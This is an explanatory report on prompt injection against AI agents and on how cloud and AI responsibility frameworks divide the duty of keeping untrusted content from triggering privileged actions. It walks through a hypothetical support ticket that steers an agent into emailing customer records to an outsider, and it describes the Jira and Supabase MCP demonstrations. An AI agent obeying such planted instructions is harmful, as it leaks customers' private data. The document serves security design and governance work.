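# Who should be responsible for separating untrusted content from an AI agent's privileged actions

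## What must be kept apart, and who could be made to do it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. Given a task, the model calls a tool, for example to search the web, query a database or send an email, then receives the result as text and repeats the process until it has finished. Agents are useful because they read material their users have not read and act in accounts their users own. This combination also exposes them to prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text so that a model reading it will follow it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email, file or tool result, so the attacker does not need direct access to the AI system.

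Language models do not reliably resist instructions planted in untrusted content. Security guidance therefore increasingly recommends a barrier outside the model, between text that strangers can write and actions that can do harm. Somebody has to build and maintain that barrier, but an agent's parts often come from several companies, and each can argue with some justification that another is responsible.

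### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasted prompt injection with an older weakness, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless web developer builds a query by adding a visitor's input to the end of a command, such as one that looks up a customer by name. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add another command, which the database will run.

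Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with an empty slot, and the database engine works out from that text alone what operation to perform. The visitor's input only fills the slot, so the database treats it as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

The cure works because a database engine executes some text and only stores or compares the rest. A language model, as David C points out, just predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far. The developer's instructions and the stranger's document go into a single sequence, with no separate slot for the document. The developer can put a heading or a warning above the document, but these are tokens too, and they influence the prediction without controlling it. Nobody can simply stop the document from influencing the output either, since a summary that didn't depend on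 the document would be useless.

His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to judge whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the whole CV as data, but nothing in how the model is built makes it treat the CV only as data.

Researchers have tried detecting injected text, training models to rank their developers' instructions above anything in the data, and marking the data more conspicuously. David C regards all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection, though he does not call a cure impossible. Later reports are consistent with his view. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel,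 a contributor to the software-security non-profit OWASP, still called the problem unsolved at a London trade conference in June 2026. In July, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days, through routes including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, and poisoned memory.

Even a complete cure for SQL injection did little while each website's builder had to remember to apply it, and prompt injection has no complete cure. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old and peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that depended on SQL had protected themselves, although the cure, parameterised queries, already existed. Breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government date from that decade, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. David C says it took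 a decade of leaks to produce the better defaults that made the attack rare.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers to see prompt injection as a case of the *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer powers induces to use its powers on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

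Tymshare's compiler (the program that translates a customer's source code) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. The directory also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

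Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then held authority from both its owner and its customer, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for his own output file, and the compiler writes the output using that capability instead of its owner's authority.

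MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault more generally. It occurs when a product passes a request from one party to another without preserving where the request came from, so the product appears to be the source.

A language model with tools fits that definition well, but David C thinks it differs from Hardy's compiler in an important way. The programmers knew whom the compiler was writing for at each line, and lacked only a way to express it. A model has no such lines, and its next request depends on everything in the sequence at once. He therefore calls it "inherently confusable", and advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools.

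### One hostile ticket

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer support tickets, which anyone can submit through a form on the retailer's website. The agent can query the customer database and send email. It has these permissions for ordinary reasons. When a customer asks where her parcel is, for example, the agent looks up the order and emails a reply. An attacker then submits a ticket through the same form.

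1. A stranger fills in the form. Most of the ticket is a plausible complaint about a late delivery. The rest addresses the model, and asks it to send other customers' details to an outside address.
2. A support worker, with the agent open in a browser tab, tells it to work through the morning's queue. The software that runs the agent joins the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and the worker's request into one sequence and sends it to the model.
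3. The model returns a request to fetch the tickets. The software passes the request to the ticketing service and adds the reply to the sequence, hostile ticket included.
4. The model, predicting now from all of that, returns a request to look up customer records. The database service checks the agent's credentials, finds them good and supplies the records.
5. The model returns a request to email the records to the stranger. The mail service checks the agent's credentials, finds them good and sends the message.

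The stranger had no right to the records but didn't need to break into any service, because every request came from the agent, which had permission. A list of approved actions would not have stopped the theft, since looking up customers and sending email would both be on it. Poireault reports that Fogel has seen allow-lists make exploitation easier in some attacks, because the commands the attacker needed were already approved.

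In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated a very similar attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's ticketing product. An outsider files a ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee runs an AI action on the ticket, the AI carries out those instructions with the employee's privileges. The data then goes back to the outsider through the ticket.

The following month, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described an attack that another firm, General Analysis, had demonstrated on a tool from the database company Supabase. The tool works over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data. In the demonstration, a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant uses a database role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which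 rows an account may see, so text in a ticket can lead the assistant to read private tables.

Supabase responded on its site in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (bilharmer, 2025), which said that no incident of a customer losing data this way had been reported and that row-level security remained fully enforced, but acknowledged that the tool had run at a higher privilege. The two descriptions are compatible because the database correctly applied its rules to an account that those rules did not restrict, which is more or less what happened at Tymshare.

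### The separation requirement

Willison calls the combination that makes such an agent exploitable the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent has all three. Meta has adapted the idea into a rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of the three in any session that does not require human approval. Fogel finds both helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two. For example, an agent that cannot send anything out might still delete records.

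A broader rule, the *separation requirement*, covers those cases. Untrusted content must not be able to trigger privileged actions unless something other than the model's own judgement has checked them. Content is untrusted if someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered it. An action is privileged if it discloses private data, changes a system, spends money or speaks in the user's name. The check could come from a person or from a fixed rule in ordinary code. For the support agent, this means that after the model reads a stranger's ticket, it cannot send the email in step 5 without such a check.

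David C relays an attractively simple version from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent that had read the hostile ticket could then do only what the stranger could do. According to The Record, the idea's author acknowledged that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", and engineers have since worked out less drastic designs. If we accept the requirement, someone has to be responsible for meeting it.

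### The parties

ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* reports that the NCSC, in its warning, called on the "designers, builders and operators" of AI systems to act, which covers nearly everyone involved. Seven kinds of party, or their software, handled the hostile ticket.

| Party | What it does | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it | Supplies the model that returns each request |
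| Agent platform | Runs the agent's loop for others | Builds the sequence and carries out the tool calls |
| Application developer | Combines a model, instructions, data and tools into a product | Wrote the standing instructions and connected the three tools |
| Tool operators | Run the services that supply tools and data | Run the ticketing, database and mail services |
| Browser or operating system | Supplies the software on which the agent's interface runs | Displays the agent and keeps the worker signed in |
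| Deploying organisation | Puts the agent to work on its own data and accounts | The retailer, which opened the form to the public and granted the permissions |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The support worker |

These are roles, and one company can hold several. Google trains the Gemini models and also makes a browser and an operating system. Atlassian sells a ticketing product and, since May 2025, has run an MCP server that connects agents to its products. A role can also be split between parties. In September 2025 Supabase had written an MCP server but did not host one, so other people ran it. bilharmer describes people who build alone, with an AI writing the code, directly on the database their customers use. They are application developer, deploying organisation and user at once, and have no security team.

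Most agents involve several companies. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of thirty agents, found that only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers run their own models, while most agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Twenty of the thirty support MCP, which also brings in outside tool operators. The Index concludes that "no single entity bears clear responsibility" in this chain of dependencies.

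### Four senses of "responsible"

That conclusion could mean several things. In the 1960s the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg separately catalogued the senses of "responsible". *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) credits them with showing how often writers had argued at cross-purposes, even with themselves, because they had not settled which sense they meant. Four senses matter for the support agent.

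A party may be *able to prevent* the harm, which depends on engineering and on the party's position. For example, the mail service could have held the message, and the retailer could have withheld the customer table. Several parties may have this ability at once.

A party may be *obliged to prevent* it by a law, a contract or a standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the duties attached to a role prospective responsibility, and distinguishes them from retrospective responsibility, which involves judging someone for what has already happened. Saying that a separation requirement binds a party means that the party has such an obligation. A badly written rule can place the obligation on a party that lacks the ability to meet it.

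A party is *accountable for a control* if it must answer for whether the control exists and works, even when others carry out the work. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), puts this idea at the core of how it divides security tasks and calls for exactly one accountable party per component. For identity and access management, it makes the cloud platform responsible for the work and the customer's organisation accountable for it. Gardner, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, stresses that people who ask who is responsible often want an explanation from someone more than they want to assign blame. After the hostile ticket, the accountable party must explain why nothing stopped the email.

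Finally, a party may be *liable for damage* and have to pay after it happens. CoSAI cites an airline that refused to honour what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares and had to pay him $812.02 after a Canadian ruling. Nobody had attacked that chatbot. A company can owe money for what its system did without any finding that it neglected a security control.

Parties to a dispute can switch between these senses without noticing. In a note to customers on the risks of MCP, Atlassian calls connecting an AI application to its products this way "a customer-elected action". It suggests precautions, including giving the AI minimal access and having a human review any change. Customers can certainly take these precautions, but Atlassian doesn't say in the note whether they must, whether they alone answer for the result, or whether they bear the loss if a ticket like the stranger's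 gets through.

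## How does cloud security divide responsibility, and how has the division held up?

A company that runs software on its own machines has to secure both the software and the machines. If it rents the machines from a cloud provider, it can't lock the server room or repair the underlying software, and the provider can't choose the customer's passwords. Cloud providers therefore publish a *shared-responsibility model*, a table of which security tasks fall to the provider and which to the customer. People often propose copying this model to decide who protects AI agents, and it has been in use long enough to see how well it works.

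### "Of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. Customers are responsible for whatever they put on top. Both have to do some of the same tasks. For example, Amazon patches its infrastructure, and customers patch their own operating systems and applications.

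The customer's share of the security work depends on what it buys. Google Cloud distinguishes rented infrastructure, a managed platform and finished software, and the provider does more of the work at each step.

| What the customer buys | The provider secures | The customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (IaaS), such as a virtual server | Buildings, hardware, network, virtualisation | Operating system, applications, firewall settings, access, data |
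| Platform (PaaS), such as a service that runs the customer's code | All of that, plus the operating system and the environment in which the code runs | Data, and a share of application controls and access |
| Software (SaaS), such as office email | Nearly everything, including the application | Who may use it, and what data goes in |

Microsoft lists four things that customers remain responsible for at every tier: their data, their endpoints (the devices people work on), their accounts and access management. Even a company that buys finished software decides who can sign in and what proof of identity they need. The three best-known failures of the cloud model all involved the kinds of duties that customers keep.

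### Public storage buckets

Customers of Amazon's storage service, S3, keep files in containers called buckets. They can make a bucket public, as a website owner might do for the site's images. Many have done so by mistake, and public buckets have caused many prominent data breaches.

Amazon could fairly say it didn't cause this, since buckets have always been private unless somebody changed them, as AWS's *Heads-Up* points out. In 2018 Amazon added an option called Block Public Access, which blocks any later attempt to make a bucket public. For years customers could still create buckets without it through Amazon's programming tools. In April 2023 Amazon turned the block on for every new bucket, so an owner who wants a public one must now remove the block first.

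*State of Cloud Security* (2024), an annual survey by the monitoring company Datadog of its customers' cloud settings, found that the share of S3 buckets with public access blocked rose from 73% to 79% in a year, but the share open to the public hardly moved, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Microsoft began blocking public access by default on new storage accounts in November 2023, and the public share there fell from 5% to 2.6%. Datadog concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", which fits Microsoft's figures better than Amazon's. However, Amazon's new default left existing buckets unchanged, and some buckets are public on purpose, so their public share is unlikely to reach zero.

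### Capital One

In 2019 a hacker stole the personal information of about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank that rented servers from Amazon. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, attributes the theft to server-side request forgery, a confused-deputy attack much like the one on Tymshare's compiler.

Software on a rented Amazon server can get information about that server from a metadata service, at a fixed address that nothing outside the server can reach. The service also supplies temporary credentials, which let the software use the customer's other Amazon resources without storing a password. In a forgery attack, an outsider gets a web application on the server to send a request the outsider has chosen, such as one for these credentials. Because the request comes from inside the server, the metadata service answers it, and the application passes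 the credentials back to the outsider.

Amazon blamed its customer, telling KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that the cause was a misconfigured web application firewall, a filter placed in front of a website. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Wyden that request forgery "was not the primary factor", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. Wyden and fellow senator Elizabeth Warren replied that Amazon "shares some responsibility" and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. According to CIO Dive, they wrote that Google and Microsoft already had mandatory protections against such attacks, and that in August 2018 a researcher had urged Amazon to adopt similar ones.

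The OCC (2020), the federal regulator of national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud and for being slow to correct the deficiencies. The bank's internal audit had also missed "numerous weaknesses" in how it managed its cloud systems, according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). These findings don't clear Amazon, because the OCC was judging only the bank. Either company could probably have prevented the theft, Capital One by configuring its firewall correctly and Amazon by making its metadata service harder to exploit.

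Amazon released a hardened service, IMDSv2, in November 2019. Software using it must first open a session with a PUT request, an unusual type, and then include the secret token it receives in every later request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass PUT requests on, and that most request forgery flaws don't let an attacker both send one and reuse the token. The service still cannot identify who originated a request, but it requires steps that an outsider working through a confused application can rarely complete.

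Amazon left the old version switched on beside the new one, and customers had to turn it off themselves. Few did so quickly. According to Datadog (2023), customers enforced the new version on 7% of their servers in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The figure for 2024 was 32%. In the same 2024 data, 70% of servers had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, so many servers still allowed the old version even though their owners could have switched it off without breaking anything.

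AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) described a gradual move to the new version of the service. Amazon's own version of Linux enforced it from March 2023, the web console's quick-start route followed in November, and newly released server types were due to follow in mid-2024. Customers could still turn the old version back on. In Datadog's 2024 data, customers enforced the new version on 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks, but on only 10% of those more than a year old. Greater awareness may explain part of that gap. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that about half of servers enforced the new version by 2025, and that older ones still lagged.

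### Snowflake

Snowflake sells a data warehouse as a cloud service, so it does most of the security work and its customers manage their own accounts. In April 2024 a criminal group began signing in to those accounts with stolen passwords. The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims* reports 165 victims. It also reports that the credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had leaked earlier, in one case as early as November 2020.

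Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's systems. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant traced every incident it handled to customer credentials that malware had stolen from computers Snowflake didn't own. TechTarget quotes Mandiant's finding that the affected customers did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. Under the division of responsibility in the table, these were the customers' failures. But Snowflake had let them protect large stores of personal and commercial data with only a password.

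Snowflake then took over part of the responsibility. It made multi-factor login the default for new accounts from October 2024 and initially promised to block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025. It pushed that date back after customers complained that the milestones were too complicated, and Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules the final stage for August to October 2026.

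Enforcement was delayed because large customers have reporting tools and automated programs that sign in with passwords and cannot receive a code on a phone. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement "may not be as simple as flipping a switch" and offers extensions to organisations that need more time. Snowflake took more than two years to retrofit a secure default, although the remedy was well understood when it began.

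### How far the pattern goes

In all three cases, many customers failed to do something that was formally their responsibility, and the provider eventually changed the default. The change came late and applied first, or only, to new resources. Because these responsibilities all originally belonged to customers, the cases don't show how well providers meet their own.

Defaults can also work against security. Microsoft's Azure automatically creates long-lived access keys with each cloud-hosted AI resource, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of Azure organisations leave them in place. Only 17% of organisations using Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, use its long-lived keys. The Azure figure may include organisations that never use their keys, so the two aren't quite comparable, but a thief could still use those keys.

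Some customers do act without a push. Between Datadog's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of organisations with a *data perimeter* rose from 40% to 55%. Customers build these perimeters themselves, using rules that refuse even valid credentials unless the request comes from a trusted account or network. Part of the rise may come from Datadog counting some newer settings for the first time, and only 2.3% of organisations used the type of policy that can cover many accounts at once. Still, the exception is real, and a provider would struggle to set these rules by default because Amazon, for example, doesn't know which networks a given retailer trusts.

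Permissions have the same limit. Datadog found in 2024 that 17.6% of Amazon servers had excessive access to data, such as permission to read every storage bucket in the account. Amazon can warn about such access, but only the customer knows whether the software needs it. The record therefore supports moving a duty to the provider when one setting suits nearly everyone, but much less so when the decision depends on the customer's business.

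### Shared fate and Secure by Design

Google Cloud, itself a provider, writes that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, and that shared responsibility "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud argues in ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* that the model's boundaries are too rigid and can leave gaps.

Google's alternative is *shared fate*. Google supplies ready-made configurations with its recommended controls already on, tells customers which settings it favours, and keeps helping them after setup. It has also arranged for customers to share data about their security with two insurers, Munich Re and Allianz, when they ask for a quote. Despite the name, Google does not take on customers' losses. Customers still own their data and access policies, and they buy the insurance from another company.

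Secure by Design, a campaign by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, goes further in principle. It asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes and to ship products with the important protections already on. Snowflake signed the campaign's voluntary pledge in 2024 and presented its plan to block password-only sign-ins as part of that commitment. The thefts happened the same year, so it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed to the plan.

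### What an agent changes

The cloud table has two columns, provider and customer, because a cloud contract has two parties. This simplifies even ordinary cloud use, which can also involve outside vendors. Datadog found in 2024 that organisations had given vendors an average of 10.2 roles in their Amazon accounts. Of these integrations, 10% had dangerously broad access and about 2% lacked a safeguard against a confused-deputy attack through the vendor. Agents normally involve more than two parties. The hostile support ticket involved seven kinds, including the company that runs the ticketing service, which has no column in the cloud table.

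A contract that divides responsibility is also harder to find for agents than for cloud services. A cloud customer accepts its provider's terms, and the table explains what they mean in practice. The retailer may have contracts with its agent platform and its mail service, but those two companies don't need one with each other, even though the theft depends on what passes between them. With MCP, an agent can even connect to a server that a stranger wrote and published for free.

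The virtualisation layer gives the cloud a fairly clean technical boundary. The customer's software runs above it and the provider's below, and each side can secure its own part. The Capital One attack exploited weaknesses on both sides at once, but investigators could still tell the firewall from the metadata service. By contrast, an agent combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's ticket in one sequence, and the model's next action depends on all of them. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, whose author's company finds flaws in AI products, says that vendors almost always answered the company's reports with "It's not our problem", because they counted only the model as theirs. The article proposes extending the cloud tiers to AI. But it also complains that these attacks cross several layers, and a table that assigns one layer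 to each party leaves nobody responsible for attacks that cross between them.

The cloud division also depends on components that behave as configured. When Block Public Access is on, any attempt to make the bucket public returns an error, regardless of who makes the request or how they word it, so a customer can be responsible for that setting. By contrast, Microsoft notes that what users type into a generative AI system, rather than what its designers decided, has a high level of influence on the output. Yet Microsoft's table of cloud responsibilities now assigns customers the task of mitigating the risk of prompt injection.

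According to Datadog's 2026 survey, AI changes the speed and scale of cloud security "but not its fundamentals". That is reasonable for the servers, credentials and permissions around an agent, where the existing division of responsibility still applies, but not for the model itself. Amazon and Snowflake were slow to change their defaults, but each had a setting that would provide most of the needed protection once it was on. No model provider has a setting that reliably stops a model from following instructions in a stranger's ticket, so a secure default for agents would have to be in the software around the model.

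## How do responsibility frameworks written for AI assign prompt injection?

The cloud table has no column for several of the companies behind an agent, so industry groups and vendors have written tables and guides for AI. Most appeared in 2026. They are voluntary guidance or product documentation, and companies that sell models or agent platforms wrote some of them and helped write others. A customer drafting a contract, or a regulator looking for an existing division of duties, will probably start with one.

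One way to test these frameworks is to check whether they make some party responsible for the barrier between untrusted content and privileged actions, or only assign related duties, such as filtering text and limiting access.

### Five layers and one accountable party

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most detailed framework. Staff from Cisco, Intel and Meta contributed to it, staff from Google, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed it, and CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May 2026. It divides an AI system into five layers: the business that uses the system, the information it handles, the application, the platform that runs the models, and the supply of the model. For each component, its tables mark every party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. The responsible party does the work, and only one party may be accountable.

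CoSAI tries this out on a prompt injection that gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal information from a connected database. Four parties are accountable, each for something different:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection, and for documenting known weaknesses in its model card, the published description of a model.
- The cloud or AI platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as isolating each customer's processes.
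- The application developer answers for guardrails, input validation and the data access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal information.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a procedure for incidents.

This is better than arguing over whose fault the leak was, but all four parties could do roughly what the list asks and still lose the data. In the hostile support ticket example, the email still goes out after each party has acted. The model provider has admitted in its model card that injections can work. The platform has isolated the retailer's processes from other customers', which doesn't affect this attack. The developer has installed a filter, which missed the ticket. The retailer has approved the agent's access to customer records, which the agent needs to do its job.

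One could read the developer's "data access controls" to include a rule that an agent working on a ticket may look up only the records of the customer who filed it. That rule would have protected the other customers' records, but CoSAI doesn't state it explicitly. The example also leaves out the agent platform.

### Who answers for a tool call?

Elsewhere CoSAI does include agent platforms, which it calls agentic providers, but their duties differ from one part of the framework to another.

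| Part of the framework | Agent platform | Application developer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of each role | Primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution | Supporting responsibility for the same controls |
| Component tables | Support | Accountable for plugins, data connections and application safety systems |
| Agents that a person approves or supervises | Supplies monitoring and enforces boundaries | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
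| Agents that mostly run alone | Shares accountability | Shares accountability |
| List of evidence to keep | An accountable party for the application layer | Also an accountable party for that layer |

The component tables assign the work on plugins and safety systems to the deploying organisation. They mark the agent platform as support for all twelve components where it has a column, from user training to computing infrastructure. The first two rows therefore can't be reconciled by saying that the platform does the work and the developer is accountable for it.

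The rows on supervision come from a scale of autonomy that runs from 0 (the agent only provides information) to 5 (it acts alone across several domains). As the level rises, accountability moves from the user to the developer, and then partly to the platform. A support agent would be at level 2 if a worker approves its emails, and at level 3 if a worker actively watches it. The developer is accountable at both levels. If the worker steps in only for exceptions, the agent is at level 4 and the platform shares the accountability.

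Sharing responsibility this way breaks the one-party rule. It also depends on a classification that the deploying organisation makes, so the retailer would help decide what two other companies are responsible for. CoSAI advises organisations to negotiate responsibilities with their vendors, but a small retailer may not have much bargaining power.

The table that divides each layer between customer and provider also doesn't clearly follow the rule. In seven places, the same layer is both "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer, and "provider-managed", which means the provider owns and operates it. Eleven of the customer's twenty cells are marked "shared", which could be consistent with the rule because a layer contains many components and each might still have one accountable party.

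### The ticket and the tool call

CoSAI's short appendix on prompts comes closest to addressing how an attack works. It lists who is responsible for the "state" of each kind of text that reaches a model. The responsible party depends on whether the customer rents bare infrastructure, builds on a platform or buys finished software.

| Text reaching the model | Infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
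|---|---|---|---|
| What the user enters | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agent platform | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

A ticket fetched through a tool has no row of its own, but it is most like a retrieved document. If the retailer builds its agent on another company's platform, responsibility for the hostile text is shared, presumably between the retailer and the platform provider, while the provider alone is responsible for the prompts that govern tool calls. No row covers the separation requirement, which concerns whether the text may lead to a tool call. The problem is smaller with finished software, where the application developer is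 responsible for both the text and the prompts, and the retailer at least knows which company to ask.

CoSAI doesn't name a primary owner for prompt injection as a whole. It supplies prompts that an organisation can give to a language model along with the framework, including one for having the model identify the "primary risk owner" for prompt injection and several other risks.

CoSAI also doesn't define any consequences for failure. It leaves enforcement, liability and repair to regulation and contracts, and advises organisations to cover them in their vendor agreements. It does list the evidence customers should require from an agent platform, which includes at least documentation of the agent's behaviour and how to override it, plus a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls over a period. A platform could supply all of this without showing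 whether a stranger's ticket can make the agent send an email.

CoSAI (2026) announced the framework with the example of a procurement agent that commits a financial firm to terms without the authority to do so. In this example, the platform is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the guardrails, and the firm for the business rules and for deciding when a person must step in. CoSAI says that ownership of such a failure should be settled before deployment, but it doesn't say who the owner should be.

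### A control that asks for separation

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security controls for cloud services, has a much longer list of AI controls, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 distributes 247 control objectives across five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. Tool operators have no separate role. The role closest to an agent platform is the orchestrated service provider, which the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) define as a supplier of platforms that integrate and govern models.

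The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) directly covers one kind of separation in control AIS-15, under which providers should enable the model "to clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". By default the control applies to all four kinds of provider, but not to the customer.

This puts the separation inside the model. The suggested methods are markers around each kind of text, labels on data and standard templates. As David C pointed out, these don't control the model. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends automated checks that the markers are present, but a provider could pass these on every request while the model still followed instructions in the ticket. Its recommended tests with hostile inputs would be more informative, but they can't make the markers enforce the separation.

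The advice for application developers fits agents even less well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* suggest tagging what users enter in the application's interface. In the support agent, this would tag the worker's innocent request to go through the queue but not the hostile ticket, which arrives from a tool.

Two other controls work outside the model. Under AIS-11, every actor, including the customer, should set and test security boundaries for agents based on their roles and the sensitivity of the data. Under AIS-13, providers should run tools in isolated environments. Isolation would not have stopped the support agent's email, because sending email was an approved use of the mail tool. A well-drawn boundary might have stopped it, but the Cloud Security Alliance doesn't say that the boundary should depend on what the agent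 has read. The guidelines also address each of these controls to several parties, so they don't make any one party accountable when a control is missing.

### One owner for everything an agent does

The Cloud Security Alliance recognises that it designed the matrix for ordinary AI services and that agents raise problems of accountability beyond the matrix's scope. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, published in June 2026, maps the matrix's controls onto a ten-layer design for agents. It also introduces an Agent Owner, who can delegate work but bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", and defines chains of accountability for agents that hand work to other agents.

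Having one accountable owner deals with attacks that cross several layers, because the same party must explain what happened whichever component failed. For the support agent, the owner would presumably be the retailer, which put the agent to work and can withhold its permissions. But if the retailer uses a platform whose software it can't change, it may be unable to add a check between the ticket and the email, and would then be accountable for a check that only another company could build.

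OpenAI, which both trains models and runs agents for customers, also holds the deploying organisation responsible for the outcome. Its August 2026 guide for corporate security chiefs, *Agent security in the enterprise*, comes very close to the separation requirement by telling organisations to "prevent untrusted context from independently authorizing consequential actions".

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. OpenAI considers telling the agent how to behave a weak defence. It relies instead on repository rules that block unsafe changes and on limits that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. A second model can check actions and recommend human review, but it should never be the only protection against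 something that must not happen automatically.

Responsibilities depend on who runs the agent. An enterprise that runs its own agent manages the software, credentials and access controls, while the model provider supplies the model's output. If another company runs the platform, that company usually becomes responsible for securing the service and isolating its customers from one another. A platform that stores credentials must also protect them and enforce the access it provides. In either case, the enterprise decides what authority to give the agent and when to require approval.

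That seems right for decisions about the business, since only the retailer knows whether emailing customer records is ever part of the job. But the platform duties OpenAI lists don't include an approval step or any way to track where text came from, and the retailer can't turn on these controls if its platform doesn't offer them.

### What cloud providers leave to the customer

Amazon gives the customer more of the responsibility. Its Bedrock service lets customers build applications and agents on models from several companies. According to AWS's *Prompt injection security*, Amazon secures Bedrock and the infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for preventing prompt injection. Amazon compares this with SQL injection, which customers of its database services must also prevent in their own code.

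The comparison with SQL injection leaves out the supplier's contribution, since database engines come with a fix that language models lack. AWS recommends, among other precautions, removing or escaping special characters and using parameterised queries. These measures are sound for databases but do little against a ticket that contains instructions in ordinary English.

Amazon also offers filters called guardrails and, for agents, a preliminary step in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe. Customers have to enable both. Amazon describes the preliminary step as examining the user's request, so in the support agent it would check the worker's request and find nothing wrong. Amazon's advice to give applications as few privileges as possible is more useful, because it limits the harm even when an injection succeeds.

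Amazon's position conflicts with CoSAI's on who should control an agent's tool calls. When Amazon runs an agent for a customer, it acts as an agent platform, and CoSAI gives agent platforms primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution. An Amazon employee reviewed CoSAI's framework, but its disclaimer says that the views in it need not be those of the reviewers' organisations.

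Microsoft makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security. It divides AI systems into three layers, the platform, the application and its use, and expects a safety system in each of the first two. The platform's safety system filters harmful instructions going into the model and harmful content coming out. The application's safety system inspects the content added to the prompt and exchanges with plugins and data sources. Both the hostile ticket and the request to send an email would pass through the application layer, so it is a good place for a barrier. But Microsoft describes inspection there, which has to recognise an attack, and doesn't specify which actions untrusted text may trigger.

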